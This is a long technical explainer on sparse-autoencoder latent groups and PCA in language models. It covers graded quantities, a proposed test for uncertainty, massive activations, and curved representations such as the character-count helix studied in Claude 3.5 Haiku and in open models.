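- **Position in a web address.** Five latents in GPT-2 fire on the string of characters after a social media site's name. Different latents are active in different parts of the string, and PCA arranges single-character tokens by position from 0 to 10. One of the five mainly responds to lower-case letters. The team hadn't measured how accurately the group gives the position.
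- **Number words.** A group in layer 0 of Gemma fires on the words "two" to "ten", but not on digits. The values of two of its latents track the size of the number. The group doesn't fire on "one".
- **Ordinal words.** A group in layer 21 of Gemma separates "first", "second" and "third", but the order becomes unclear after "fourth" or "fifth". The lower words have more specific latents, while the higher ones share a latent.

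The gap at "one" seems to come from the SAE. The team trained a linear classifier to detect number words in the activations. The SAE latent whose direction best matched the classifier's responds most strongly to "one". It was missing from the group because it rarely fires with the other number latents. The team suspects feature absorption. A group for months in GPT-2 similarly lacked a latent for May. A researcher who tested only the number-word group could conclude that Gemma's scale starts at two, although the activations contain a direction that covers all ten words.

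Groups also became smaller in wider SAEs, and the fraction of latents that belonged to any group fell and then levelled off. Clarke and colleagues suggest that small SAEs have to combine coarse latents, whereas a larger one could give each position in a web address its own latent. If so, the intermediate mixtures could result from the SAE's size.

However, the decline isn't good evidence against graded quantities. If a wider SAE divides a quantity into narrower ranges, fewer of its latents fire together, and Jaccard overlap fails to show that they are related. Bhalla and colleagues later trained wider SAEs on Llama-3.1-8B, and latents for calendar years still had overlapping tuning curves, so intermediate mixtures aren't limited to small SAEs or small models.

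### The word "how"

Clarke and colleagues also suggest that an intermediate position can reflect ambiguity rather than an intermediate quantity. A group of five latents in GPT-2 fires on different uses of the word "how": questions ("How did you guys meet?"), degree ("how difficult this issue is") and manner ("how doctors can ethically use…"). Clear examples lie at the extremes of the PCA plot, and phrases such as "how I train you", which could be part of a question or a statement, lie between them. Several latents are active at once on these phrases, which the team tentatively interprets as the model representing two possible readings of the word.

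The same pattern appears for possessives in Gemma. One latent responds to named people or groups, another to generic people such as "the plaintiffs", and a third to objects. Along the line from named to generic people, one latent's value falls roughly linearly as the other's rises. This mixture more plausibly reflects uncertainty about which category applies than a real intermediate value, because a possessor isn't 40% named and 60% generic. The curves alone can't distinguish the two cases, since two latents that represent the ends of a temperature scale would produce the same curves.

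Neither result proves that the model is unsure. The team chose examples along the plot and judged which were ambiguous, without comparing the latent values with the model's predictions. There is independent evidence, though, that networks can represent uncertainty as a position. Levinson describes how small transformers trained on sequences from a process with hidden states learn to represent the probability of each state. With three possible states, the activations form a triangle, with certainty about a state at a corner and uncertainty inside. With two states, they form a line segment. Levinson excluded groups with only two extremes from the search in Gemma-2-9B because they have the same shape as an ordinary linear feature.

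If a model represents an even chance of a cold or a hot day as the average of the cold and hot activations, no readout from a straight scale can distinguish that uncertainty from a mild day. The average is the midpoint of the segment between cold and hot, which is also where mild weather should be. Two latents for the ends would also have the same values in both cases. On a curved path the two cases can differ, because the average of the ends lies on the straight line between them rather than on the curve.

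### A proposed test for uncertainty

The following test is a proposal, not an established method. It compares a confident middle value with uncertainty between two extremes, using prompts such as these:

- "It is 20 °F outside" and "It is 100 °F outside" (the ends)
- "It is 60 °F outside" (a confident middle)
- "It is either 20 °F or 100 °F outside" (uncertainty)
- "It is 20 °F in Minneapolis and 100 °F in Phoenix" (both ends, with no uncertainty)

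The test requires several versions of each prompt, with different temperatures and wording. The researcher records the group coordinate, then adds "which is" to the end of each prompt to get the model's next-word probabilities.

| Measurement | Confident middle | Uncertain between the ends |
|---|---|---|
| Group coordinate | Near the middle | Possibly also near the middle |
| Latents, if they tile the range | Middle latents active | Latents for both ends active |
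| Next word | Words for mild weather | A mixture of words for cold and for heat |
| After a clarification | Coordinate stays in the middle | Coordinate moves to one end |

The next-word prediction has a precise form. If the model is unsure between the low and high ends, its probabilities should be close to

w · P(low) + (1 − w) · P(high)

for some weight w between 0 and 1. Suppose that the probabilities of "freezing", "mild" and "hot" are (0.8, 0.2, 0) at the low end and (0, 0.2, 0.8) at the high end. Every mixture then gives "mild" a probability of 0.2. If a prompt gives (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) instead, no choice of w can account for it. The score is the distance to the closest mixture, measured as half the sum of the absolute differences, which here is 0.6. A score near 0 suggests uncertainty, while a high score suggests a separate middle value.

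In the steering experiment by Bhalla and colleagues, "nice" became likely partway along the path. Because "nice" isn't a mixture of "freezing" and "burning", this result gives some reason to expect high scores for temperature. The weekday experiment can provide such evidence only if some output is specific to the time between Wednesday and Thursday.

To clarify the uncertain prompt, the researcher could add "The thermometer confirms the lower figure" to it, and add a neutral sentence of similar length to the other prompts. Both measurements have to come from a token after the added sentence, because a language model computes each token's activation only from the text up to that point.

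The output might reflect uncertainty that the model stores outside the group. To check this, the researcher can transfer only the group's part of the activation into a neutral prompt and recompute the score. The prompt about Minneapolis and Phoenix tests whether the group simply averages the temperatures mentioned in the text. It may be doing so if this prompt has the same coordinate as the uncertain prompt.

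Levinson's comparison of whole groups with their best single latents closely resembles this proposal. On inputs away from the corners, where uncertainty should matter most, 4 of the 13 groups from Gemma-2-9B passed. A group that seemed to track grammatical person passed near the corners but failed away from them. Passing doesn't show that a group represents uncertainty, because a confident middle value can also predict the next token. Levinson's test also predicts log probabilities. Under uncertainty, the probabilities should be weighted averages, but their logarithms generally won't be, so the comparison with mixtures is more specific to uncertainty.

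## When does principal component analysis find the same direction?

PCA does not require an SAE, so if it finds the same axis as a group of latents, that axis is less likely to be an artefact of how one SAE divided up the activations. But researchers run PCA on three different kinds of data, and the results can differ even for the same latents and inputs.

### Activations, latent values and rebuilt vectors

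On each input, a group of m latents adds the vector r = Dz to the reconstruction, where z lists the latents' values and the columns of D are their decoder directions.

| Analysis | Data for each input | What a component is | What the result depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation PCA | The activation x | A direction in activation space | Everything the model stores at that token |
| Latent PCA | The group's latent values z | A weight for each latent | Which latents fire together, and how strongly |
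| Reconstruction PCA | The rebuilt vector r | A direction in activation space | The latent values and the decoder directions |

Bhalla and colleagues used activation PCA for their steering experiment, Clarke and colleagues plotted latent PCA, and Engels and colleagues plotted reconstruction PCA.

The covariance matrix for reconstruction PCA follows from the latent values and the decoder directions. Let C be the covariance matrix of z, and let a bar mark a mean. Since r − r̄ = D(z − z̄), the covariance of the rebuilt vectors is

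E[(r − r̄)(r − r̄)ᵀ] = D · E[(z − z̄)(z − z̄)ᵀ] · Dᵀ = DCDᵀ

If the decoder directions have length one and are perpendicular to each other, DᵀD is the identity matrix. A latent component a with Ca = λa then maps to the direction Da in activation space, and DCDᵀ(Da) = DCa = λ(Da). Da is therefore a principal component of the reconstruction with the same variance, λ, so latent PCA and reconstruction PCA agree. For decoder directions of length one, any disagreement comes from nonzero cosine similarities between them.

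PCA on the activations also captures variation from outside the group. Suppose x = r + s, where r is the group's contribution and s contains the other latents' contributions and the reconstruction error. The covariance of x is then the covariance of r, plus the covariance of s, plus terms for how r and s vary together. The leading component of x is only sure to match that of r when s varies much less than r on the inputs used.

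### Ten correlated latents

Suppose ten latents each have variance 1, and every pair has correlation 0.5. Weighting each latent by 1/√10 gives a coordinate with variance 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5. Any unit-length weighting that sums to zero gives a variance of 0.5. The total variance is 10, so the first component of latent PCA accounts for 55% and each of the other nine for 5%. For m unit-variance latents with the same positive correlation ρ between every pair, the first component's share is (1 + (m − 1)ρ)/m.

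This result doesn't show whether the latents form a continuum. Suppose each latent's value is the sum of a shared part and a private part with equal variance, which gives the correlation of 0.5. The shared part could be temperature, spread evenly over a range, or a binary variable that is on in texts about beaches and off in all others. PCA uses only the covariance matrix, which is the same in both cases, so the first component explains 55% of the variance in both.

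Positions along the component can distinguish the two cases. If the shared part is a switch that is on half the time, averaging the ten latents leaves two clusters about six standard deviations apart, but if it is temperature, the positions fill the range.

In reconstruction PCA, similar decoder directions raise the first component's share of the variance further. If every pair of decoder directions has a cosine similarity of 0.5, the first component explains 93% of the variance in the rebuilt vectors. It would still explain 55% if the ten latents were uncorrelated, so similar decoder directions alone can produce a high share.

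### Five tiles

Now suppose five latents divide a quantity's range without overlap, so that each equals 1 on its own fifth of the inputs and 0 elsewhere. Each latent's variance is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, and the covariance of each pair is 0 − 0.2 × 0.2 = −0.04. The five latents always sum to 1, so the equal weighting has no variance. Every unit-length weighting that sums to zero has a variance of 0.2. Latent PCA therefore finds four components that each explain 25% of the variance, and any four perpendicular axes in that space are equally valid.

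Latent PCA doesn't recover the order of the tiles because swapping any two of them leaves the covariance matrix unchanged. The decoder directions can provide the order. If the five directions fan out from −36° to 36°, as in the five-tile code for a straight segment, the first component of reconstruction PCA explains 97% of the variance, and the tiles' positions along it are −0.59, −0.31, 0, 0.31 and 0.59. If the decoder directions were perpendicular, reconstruction PCA would give the same four equal components as latent PCA and would not recover the order.

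When tiles overlap, the latent values can reflect the order of the levels. The three overlapping tiles used earlier have values (1, 0.5, 0, 0, 0), (0, 0.5, 1, 0.5, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 0.5, 1) over five equally common levels. The first component of latent PCA is the low latent minus the high latent. It places the five levels in order, at 0.71, 0.35, 0, −0.35 and −0.71.

But this component explains only 54% of the variance. The other 46% is in a component that contrasts the middle of the range with both ends. If the middle latent were twice as strong, that contrast would come first with 72%, and the component that captures the order would come second. Dividing each latent by its standard deviation before running PCA puts the order component first again, with 52%. This also magnifies latents that almost never fire, so it can cause problems in a group with very uneven firing rates.

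### A concept beside a stronger one

Suppose a model stores temperature along one direction with a variance of 1, and formality along a perpendicular direction with a variance of 4. If temperature and formality are uncorrelated, the first principal component of the activations is the formality direction, which accounts for 80% of the variance, and the second is the temperature direction.

If the two directions are 60° apart instead, neither component points along the temperature direction. The first is 7° from the formality direction. The second has to be perpendicular to the first, and its cosine similarity with the temperature direction is only 0.80. An SAE's decoder directions don't have to be perpendicular, so it could represent both quantities exactly.

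PCA is even less likely to find the direction for a rare quantity. If only 1% of tokens mention a temperature, and all other tokens are at the mean, then a variance of 1 among the mentions becomes 0.01 over the whole corpus. Prompts that vary only in temperature remove the variation in formality, so activation PCA is much more useful on controlled prompts than on ordinary text.

Whitening is another way to reduce the effect of high-variance directions. It divides the positions along each component by their standard deviation, so every component has a variance of 1. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) reports that Saraswatula and Klindt (2025) found that whitening activations before training made SAEs better at detecting concepts from a few latents, but worse at reconstruction. After whitening, PCA can't rank the components, because they all have the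 same variance.

### When overall strength comes first

Even within a group that concerns only temperature, the first component may measure how strongly temperature is present. In the earlier example, inputs that mention temperature have activations (1, t), where t is spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the others have activations (0, 0). If a fraction p of the inputs mention temperature, the variance is p(1 − p) along the first axis, which shows whether temperature is mentioned, and p/3 along the second, which shows how high it is.

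| Inputs that mention a temperature | Share of variance: mention | Share of variance: amount |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 75% | 25% |
| 50% | 60% | 40% |
| 67% | 50% | 50% |
| 100% | 0% | 100% |

The amount is the first principal component only when more than two-thirds of the inputs mention a temperature. Even when every input mentions one, strength can be the first component if it varies enough between texts.

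Latent PCA has a similar tendency. If every pair of latents in a group has a positive covariance, then by the Perron–Frobenius theorem all weights in the first component have the same sign. This component is a weighted sum that mostly measures how active the group is overall. Every later component is perpendicular to the first, so it gives some latents positive weights and others negative ones, and a contrast between cold and hot latents can only appear in one of these later components.

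Some of the GPT-2 Small clusters that Engels and colleagues plotted fit this account. In a cluster of numbers, the second component of the rebuilt vectors tracked the numbers' values. In a cluster of money amounts, the first component seemed to relate to cents and the second to dollars. In a cluster of years, the second and third components possibly formed a circle representing the year within the century. The first component can also capture the ordering, as in a cluster where it separated Republicans from Democrats. Other clusters appeared to contrast left with right, up with down, or long with short.

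These impressions come from looking through thousands of plots, covering the 500 clusters with the most similar decoder directions. Most clusters had no obvious structure. The first component of the number cluster may plausibly be overall strength, but nobody has shown this. Correlating the component with the sum of the cluster's latent values would test it.

### Vector length and massive activations

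The first principal component of a model's activations may measure little more than the length of the activation vector. Lee (2026), in *When Language Describes the Impossible*, recorded activations from Google's Gemma 3 4B on 85 prompts, including paradoxes, contradictions and ordinary statements. At layer 12, the first component accounted for 92.2% of the variance, and its correlation with vector length was 0.99995. When Lee scaled all the vectors to length one and ran PCA again, the first component's share fell to 26.1%.

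The PCA plots didn't separate the four kinds of statement. But a linear classifier at the same layer distinguished coherent from incoherent statements in cases it hadn't been trained on, with a balanced accuracy of 0.69, where 0.5 is chance, so the information was present but accounted for little variance. Several of the SAE latents that Lee picked out as possible detectors of a kind of statement also correlated with vector length, by as much as 0.91 in absolute value, so a group of them could agree with the first component for reasons unrelated to meaning.

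Massive activations are an extreme source of variance. They are unusually large values in a few entries of the activation vector at a few token positions. They depend little on the input, and other tokens attend to the positions that have them. Delisle and Tan found that the first component's share of variance in the middle layers of ten language models ranged from 70% in Gemma-2-9B to 99.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B, with GPT-2 at 97%. Leaving out the first token of each text reduced the share in Llama-3.1-8B from 97% to 3%, but in Qwen-2.5-7B it was still 99.7%.

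They trained several TopK SAEs on each model and measured each latent's alignment with the first component as the squared cosine of the angle between the latent's decoder direction and the component. In each SAE, between 38 and 106 latents, about 1% of the latents in use, were partly aligned with the component and together reconstructed it. At most 2.6% of these partly aligned latents had a match in an SAE trained from another random seed. Five of the ten SAEs had a latent with an alignment of at least 0.6, and these latents recurred in every run.

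Delisle and Tan call the partly aligned latents tiles, but these latents fire together rather than responding to successive parts of a range, and their contributions outside the first component cancel. For example, two decoder directions at 60° on either side of the component, each with a latent value of 1, sum to a vector of length 1 along it. One aligned latent with a value of 1 gives the same result. TopK limits only the number of active latents, so it does not favor either solution, and many other combinations also work.

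An L1 penalty does distinguish them, because it is 2 for the pair and 1 for the aligned latent. When Delisle and Tan added this penalty to TopK training on GPT-2, sparsity and reconstruction barely changed. Among the 50 latents that most worsen the model's predictions when set to zero, the share that matched between seeds rose from 6.4% to 94.9%. But the number of partly aligned latents grew from 65 to 1,307 per SAE. These latents became much more reproducible and were not replaced by a single aligned latent.

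This can mislead when a group of latents comes from an unsupervised search. Latents that reconstruct the first component may well form a group, and PCA will then show that they share a direction, but that direction marks a few unusual token positions and needn't represent how much of any property the text has.

Massive activations also make variance explained a poor guide to an SAE's quality. If w₁ is the first component's share of the variance, then the total unexplained share is

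U = w₁U₁ + (1 − w₁)U_rest

where U₁ and U_rest are the unexplained shares of the variance along the component and outside it. SAEs rebuild the first component almost perfectly, so U is close to (1 − w₁)U_rest. The SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance and left 33% of the variance outside the first component unexplained. A cut-off of 85%, like the one Bhalla and colleagues applied to their Llama-3.1-8B SAEs, would be easy to pass if the data included the first token of each text.

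To fix this, Delisle and Tan subtract the first component from the activations, train the SAE on the remainder and add the component back to the reconstruction. In the affected models, this raised the share of the 50 most important latents with matches in SAEs trained from other seeds from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Researchers can use the same subtraction to test whether a group of latents' agreement with PCA depends on massive activations.

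### Latents at one end of a component

Stolfo, Wu and Sachan (2025) report in *Antipodal Pairing and Mechanistic Signals in Dense SAE Latents* that SAE latents that fire very often align with the principal components of language model activations. These latents typically come in opposed pairs like those described earlier, so one component corresponds to two latents.

*Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Benson, Yang and Reichstein, 2026) compares principal components with SAE decoder directions on satellite data. Google's AlphaEarth model represents each 10-metre square of land by a vector with 64 entries. The comparison used one of several SAEs trained on these vectors, each with 1,024 latents. For five of the first six components, the closest decoder direction belonged to one of the six latents that dominated the SAE's code. The absolute cosine similarities were between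 0.51 and 0.79. The closest of 1,024 random directions would have a similarity of about 0.41, so the lower end of this range is only modestly better than chance.

For the first three components, the latent's value also had a correlation of 0.69 to 0.83 with the position along the component. Latent values can't be negative, so each of these latents covers only one end of its component, which limits the correlation. If positions were normally distributed, even a latent that equalled the position on the positive half and was zero on the other half would have a correlation of only 0.86 with it. One could test whether the SAE represents the whole component by subtracting the value of a latent for the opposite end and checking whether the correlation rises towards 1.

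Latents can agree with PCA and still be poor measures of a single concept. The leading components vary mainly between regions of the world, and the matching latents mostly encode where a place is. For example, the latent closest to the first component is active in boreal regions. Benson and colleagues suggest that training favours such directions because they have the most variance. A concept found on several continents, such as woody vegetation, may then be spread over several regional latents.

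### Months and colours from latent values alone

Peng and colleagues used latent PCA to test how much geometry the latent values contain. They chose twelve latents related to months from their Gemini SAE with 131,072 latents, and computed their values on the 366 dates from "January 1" to "December 31". PCA on these values recovered a manifold of dates, which they compared with PCA on the original embeddings. They repeated this with eight latents on 374 colour codes. Latent PCA uses only the latent values, not the decoder directions, so the structure came entirely from how those values vary together.

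As the five-tile example shows, latent PCA can find the calendar order only if latents for neighbouring months overlap or vary within a month. If each month's latent fired with equal strength in its own month and nowhere else, PCA would find eleven nearly equal components and no calendar order. If the overlap depends only on how far apart two months are, two components form waves around the year and together arrange the dates in a ring.

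Peng and colleagues argue that their result reconciles curved shapes with a model built from separate atomic features. The result shows that a small group of latents can represent such a shape. However, they selected the latents and filtered the colours after exploring the data, so the result is an illustration and doesn't estimate how often latent PCA would find an order in a group selected without labels.

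### PCA against SAEs on larger tests

PCA usually reconstructs activations less accurately than an SAE with the same number of active units, partly because an SAE can use different latents for each input, while PCA normally uses the same leading components for every input. To isolate this effect, Benson and colleagues also tested a version of PCA that keeps the 16 largest coefficients for each 10-metre square. The table gives the share of variance explained on AlphaEarth and on Tessera, a second satellite model with 128 entries per vector.

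| Method, with about 16 active units | AlphaEarth | Tessera |
|---|---|---|
| First 16 components | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| Largest 16 components for each square | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| SAE with a random, untrained decoder | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| BatchTopK SAE | 0.97 | 0.92 |

Choosing components separately for each square closed 67% of the gap between PCA and the SAE on AlphaEarth, and 50% on Tessera. The rest of the gap comes from the SAE's learned set of directions. In language models, Delisle and Tan found that SAEs with 64 active latents explained more of the variance outside the first principal component than PCA with 64 components did, even when the components were chosen separately for each input. The SAEs still left 12–33% of that variance unexplained.

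An SAE can reconstruct activations better than PCA without being better at finding a given quantity. On controlled temperature prompts, a single principal component might order the prompts perfectly by temperature while explaining much less variance than an SAE's full set of latents.

Benson and colleagues also compared how specific each PCA component and SAE latent is by checking which of 20 groups of land types and features, such as water or cropland, it could detect. On AlphaEarth, a PCA component typically responded to 9 of the 20 groups. In one trained SAE, 88% of the latents responded to at most one group, and most of these responded to none. But so did 89% of the latents in the SAE with random decoder directions. Sparsity alone can produce this difference from PCA, because a latent that rarely fires can't track a common land type. The difference therefore doesn't show that the SAE's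 directions are more meaningful than PCA's.

The components PCA finds also depend heavily on which texts the researcher collects. Peng and colleagues found far fewer matches between collections for components than for SAE latents. The median share of components that matched was 1%.

Some of this instability arises because components with similar variances rotate easily. Suppose two components have variances of 2 and 1.9, and a new data set adds a covariance of 0.1 between them. Both components rotate by 32°. If their variances were 2 and 1, the same change would rotate them by only 6°. Most of an embedding's thousands of components are close in variance to others, so they can rotate freely while spanning much the same space. The low match rate is a serious problem for reading each component as a concept, but it is weaker evidence against a leading component whose variance is much larger than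 the next one's.

### Measuring agreement

To compare a group coordinate with a component, a researcher first has to turn the coordinate into a direction. If the coordinate is w·z, with one weight in w for each latent, the obvious candidate is Dw, the weighted sum of the decoder directions. This can be badly wrong. A better choice is the direction in which the rebuilt vector moves, on average, as the coordinate rises. The slopes of a linear regression of r on w·z give this direction:

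DCw/(wᵀCw)

For five tiles spread from −36° to 36°, weights of 1 to 5 give the correct order. The regression direction points exactly along the quantity and matches the first component of reconstruction PCA. Dw, the weighted sum of the tiles' directions, has a cosine similarity of 0.21 with that component because it mostly points along the tiles' average direction.

The next step is to compute the cosine similarity between this direction and the component, taking the absolute value because a component's sign is arbitrary. The square of this similarity is the share of the direction's squared length that lies along the component. For the AlphaEarth latents, cosines of 0.51 to 0.79 correspond to shares of 26–62%. Whether a similarity is high depends on the number of dimensions. Among 32,768 random directions in Llama-3.1-8B's 4,096 dimensions, the closest to a given component would typically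 have an absolute cosine similarity of about 0.07. Among 1,024 random directions in AlphaEarth's 64 dimensions, the closest would typically have one of about 0.41.

Comparing components one at a time can miss agreement if the same components appear in a different order. For example, the first component of a temperature group may measure strength and the second the amount on ordinary text, while the amount comes first on temperature prompts. The two first components are then perpendicular, although the first two components may span the same plane in both cases. Principal angles can detect this shared plane. If the columns of U and V are orthonormal bases for the two subspaces, the singular values of UᵀV are the cosines of the principal angles, and they all equal 1 when the subspaces are the same. The subspaces must be small, because the full set of components spans every direction. In d dimensions,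 a random direction's squared cosine with a subspace of k components averages k/d, which for ten components is 0.2% in Llama-3.1-8B but 16% in AlphaEarth.

The correlation between positions on held-out inputs measures whether the two coordinates arrange inputs in the same way, which they can do even when their directions differ. In the example with temperature and formality 60° apart, the second component's cosine similarity with the temperature direction was 0.80, but positions along it had a correlation of 0.96 with temperature. Even two perpendicular directions, one for temperature and one for the size of the written number, would give nearly the same positions on prompts that always use Fahrenheit.

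All of these measures need a comparison with random groups. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in their survey of interpretability research, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that papers often omit baselines such as random activations. Random vectors are too weak a baseline here, because trained latents tend to follow the high-variance directions regardless of what they represent. A better baseline is random groups of latents from the same SAE, with the same number of latents and similar firing rates and strengths as the group being tested.

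For temperature, the whole comparison could run as follows:

1. Divide the prompts into a fitting set and a test set, with different temperatures and wordings in each.
2. On the fitting set, compute the first few components of activation PCA and the direction of the group coordinate.
3. Choose the component whose positions correlate best with temperature on the fitting set. Partial least squares would use the labels to find the direction itself, so it isn't an unsupervised check.
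4. On the test set, measure the correlation between the component and the group coordinate, and the correlation of each with temperature, token count and vector length. Also record the cosine similarity between their directions.
5. Repeat the procedure with several hundred matched random groups, fitting their weights in the same way.

The evidence would be strongest if a component and the group agreed with each other and with temperature much better than the random groups do, and still agreed after the researcher scaled all activations to the same length. If the group orders the test temperatures well but no single component does, a stronger concept may have kept any one component from following temperature. If the first two or three components together contain the group's direction and all of them change systematically with temperature, the activations may also follow a curve as temperature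 changes.

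## Is the path a straight line or a curve?

The number of quantities that a group of latents represents can differ from the number of dimensions its path occupies. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, illustrate this kind of difference with a dinosaur drawn as one unbroken line. Distance along the line is enough to specify any point on it, but PCA finds two components, neither of which measures that distance. A group of latents could likewise represent temperature alone, along a path that needs two or six dimensions.

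### A half-circle that looks straight

Suppose an input's activation is (cos θ, sin θ), where θ is spread evenly between −90° and 90°. The points form a semicircle of radius 1. The second coordinate has a variance of 1/2. The first has a mean of 2/π and a variance of 1/2 − (2/π)², or about 0.095. The first principal component runs along the second coordinate and holds 0.5/0.595, or 84%, of the variance. It also orders every point correctly, because sin θ increases with θ over this range. But the midpoint between the two ends is the centre of the circle, which is a distance of 1 from every point on the curve.

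A linear readout of the angle does even better, with an R² of 96/π⁴, or 0.986. Shorter and longer arcs compare as follows:

| Arc | First component's share of variance | R² of a linear readout of the angle | Order along the first component | Distance from the midpoint between the ends to the middle of the arc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | 96% | 0.999 | Perfect | 0.29 radii |
| 180° | 84% | 0.986 | Perfect | 1 radius |
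| 270° | 67% | 0.90 | Reverses over the outer sixth at each end | 1.71 radii |

A strongly curved path can still produce a perfect order, a dominant first component and a near-perfect linear readout. Reversals in the order appear only when the arc is longer than 180°.

### Tests for straightness

Better tests start from the average activation at each level of the quantity, which removes most of the variation due to wording. One test checks whether several coordinates fit these averages better than one. The researcher finds the principal components of the averages from half of the texts, then measures how much of the variance among the other half's averages they explain. The second component adds almost nothing on a straight path, but raises the share from 84% to 100% on the half-circle. The fit shouldn't use the quantity's own scale, because a straight path with logarithmic spacing would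 then look bent.

A plot of the residuals can reveal a gentler bend. The researcher subtracts each average's projection onto the best-fitting line and plots what remains against the quantity. On a straight path, the residuals scatter around zero. On the half-circle, they rise from −0.64 at one end to 0.36 in the middle and fall back to −0.64 at the other end.

The third test tracks the local direction, which is the step from one level's average to the next. On a straight path, all steps are parallel. On a half-circle with eleven levels, each step turns by 18° from the one before, so the last step points almost opposite to the first. Noise can also make the steps turn, because successive steps share an average, and an error in that average pushes them in opposite directions. Pure noise gives successive steps an average cosine of about −0.5, or a turn of about 120°. Using separate texts for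 each step removes this bias, and longer steps reduce the effect of noise.

The path's shape can also depend on where the researcher measures it. Language models rescale the activation vector to a standard length before most computations, and this can bend a straight path. If the activations for temperature inputs were just (1, t), with t between −1 and 1, rescaling would turn the straight segment into a 90° arc. The path bends much less when other components make up most of the vector's length.

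### Counting characters in Claude 3.5 Haiku

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025), the most detailed study of a curved path, examines how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text wrapped at a fixed width. To predict where a line ends, the model has to count the characters since the last break, but its input contains only tokens of varying length, with no character count. The researchers removed the line breaks from a collection of prose and rewrapped it at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model predicted the breaks with high probability at every width.

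A linear readout of the count, fitted to activations after layer 1, had an R² of 0.985, almost the same as the half-circle's. The team warns that this doesn't mean the model stores the count along a line. They made little progress at first, using such readouts and swapping activations, and found their lead by looking at the latents.

The latents came from a crosscoder with 10 million latents, an SAE variant that covers several layers at once. Ten of them together cover the range of character counts with smooth, overlapping tuning curves, and two are active for most counts. In an early example, one latent fired at about 35 to 55 characters and another at about 45 to 65. The ranges widen as the count grows, much as people's sense of number becomes less precise for larger numbers.

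Crosscoders of different sizes learned latents with very similar ranges. Gurnee and colleagues take this as evidence that the runaway tiling Michaud and colleagues described doesn't happen here. Some latents did split. Three covered roughly the same 20 to 45 characters, but one fired at all line widths, another fired more on wide lines, and the third fired more near the end of the line.

The team averaged the layer-2 activations for each count from 1 to 150 and ran PCA on the averages. Six components explained 95% of the variance. The path resembles a helix in the first three components and a more complicated twist in the next three. Activations rebuilt from the ten latents alone follow nearly the same curve, with slight kinks near the decoder directions. The count is therefore represented across six dimensions and ten latents, with combinations of two or three neighbouring latents representing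 intermediate counts.

### Ringing

The averages for nearby counts point in similar directions. As the counts get further apart, the cosine similarity between their averages becomes negative, then positive again. Gurnee and colleagues call this pattern ringing, and the decoder directions show it too.

They explain the ripples with an idealised ring of 150 vectors, each similar to its neighbours and perpendicular to the rest. Such a ring needs many dimensions, and the best five-dimensional approximation keeps only the slowest waves in the pattern of similarities. A few slow waves can't add up to a narrow peak without ripples on both sides. The same ripples appeared in a simulation of 100 points on a six-dimensional sphere, where each point attracted its nearest neighbours and repelled the others. For the real counts, waves of fixed frequency explained at most 10% less variance than the same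 number of principal components.

### Why a model might bend the path

Gurnee and colleagues give two reasons for the curvature. The first is that a curve in several dimensions can separate neighbouring counts while keeping all the vectors at a similar length. To place 150 counts along one ray with a fixed gap between neighbours, the model would need some very long vectors, and rescaling them to a standard length would squeeze the counts together.

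The second reason is that curves let the model compare the current character count with the line width, which it must do to detect the end of a line. Attention heads, which let one token draw information from earlier ones, make this comparison by taking inner products. If both numbers lay on straight lines through the origin, the inner product would be proportional to their product, which doesn't indicate whether they are equal. With curves, a head can rotate one to line up with the other. Gurnee and colleagues found heads whose weights match each count to a slightly larger line width, so these heads respond most strongly when the line is almost full. Several heads with different offsets together distinguish how many characters remain.

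The curvature varies across the model's layers. About 90% of the way through the model, the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word lie along nearly perpendicular paths that bend only moderately. The team analysed both over a range of 1 to 15, where resolution is less of a problem. A flat boundary in a three-dimensional space built from the two paths predicted line breaks with an AUC of 0.91, where 0.5 is chance.

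### Interventions on the count

To check that the model uses the subspace, the team zeroed the activations along the leading components at one early layer. This made the model's predictions much worse only where the next token was a line break. As a control, the team removed a random subspace of the same size.

In a second intervention, the team used a prompt whose last line had 42 characters. They subtracted the average activation for that count and added the average for another count, at three early layers and the last two tokens. Making this change only within the six-dimensional subspace was enough to alter whether the model broke the line. This is stronger evidence than the ablation because it links positions in the subspace to particular counts.

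### Reproductions in open models

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) repeats much of the analysis on downloadable models, using 1,000 web documents wrapped at 150 characters. The table shows the layer where a linear readout of the count worked best. To measure rotation, T-Tech averaged the points for each count in the plane of the first two components and computed the average's angle around the centre. The last two columns give the share of one-character steps that turn in the dominant direction and the number of characters in a full turn, estimated from a straight-line fit to the angles.

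| Model | Layer | R² of linear readout | Variance in first three components | Steps turning the same way | Characters per turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 0.79 | 97.1% | 99.2% | 155 |
| Qwen3-8B | 5 | 0.85 | 95.3% | 97.7% | 154 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 11 | 0.87 | 93.9% | 80.0% | 155 |
| GPT-2 | 6 | 0.36 | 78.8% | 57.7% | 177 |

GPT-2's steps turn the same way only slightly more often than chance. GPT-2 models are also poor at predicting line breaks. The largest got 19.7% right, compared with 63.8% for the smaller Pythia-410m, so size alone doesn't explain the difference.

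T-Tech also looked for position latents in public SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and GPT-2. It ranked latents by how much their average value varied with position, so a latent didn't have to be monotonic to qualify. The top 20 in each model peaked at positions across almost the whole range. For example, one Llama latent peaked near 62 characters and one Gemma latent near 69. In Llama and Gemma, projecting the averages onto the space spanned by the selected latents' directions preserved the curve almost completely. This shows that the directions contain the curve, but Gurnee and colleagues tested the latents themselves more strictly by reconstructing the curve from latent values.

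*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (Todd, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar path at layer 5 of Llama-3.1-8B. Three components accounted for 96.8% of the variance among the averages. Two rotate as the count grows, while the third rises almost monotonically. Such a helix contains a nearly straight coordinate, which helps explain why linear readouts work. An ideal helix accounted for 69% of the variance of individual tokens, so single inputs follow the path much less closely than the averages do.

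Removing the three components sharply increased the error in predicting line breaks, but removing three random dimensions had no effect. A stronger control would remove three other high-variance components.

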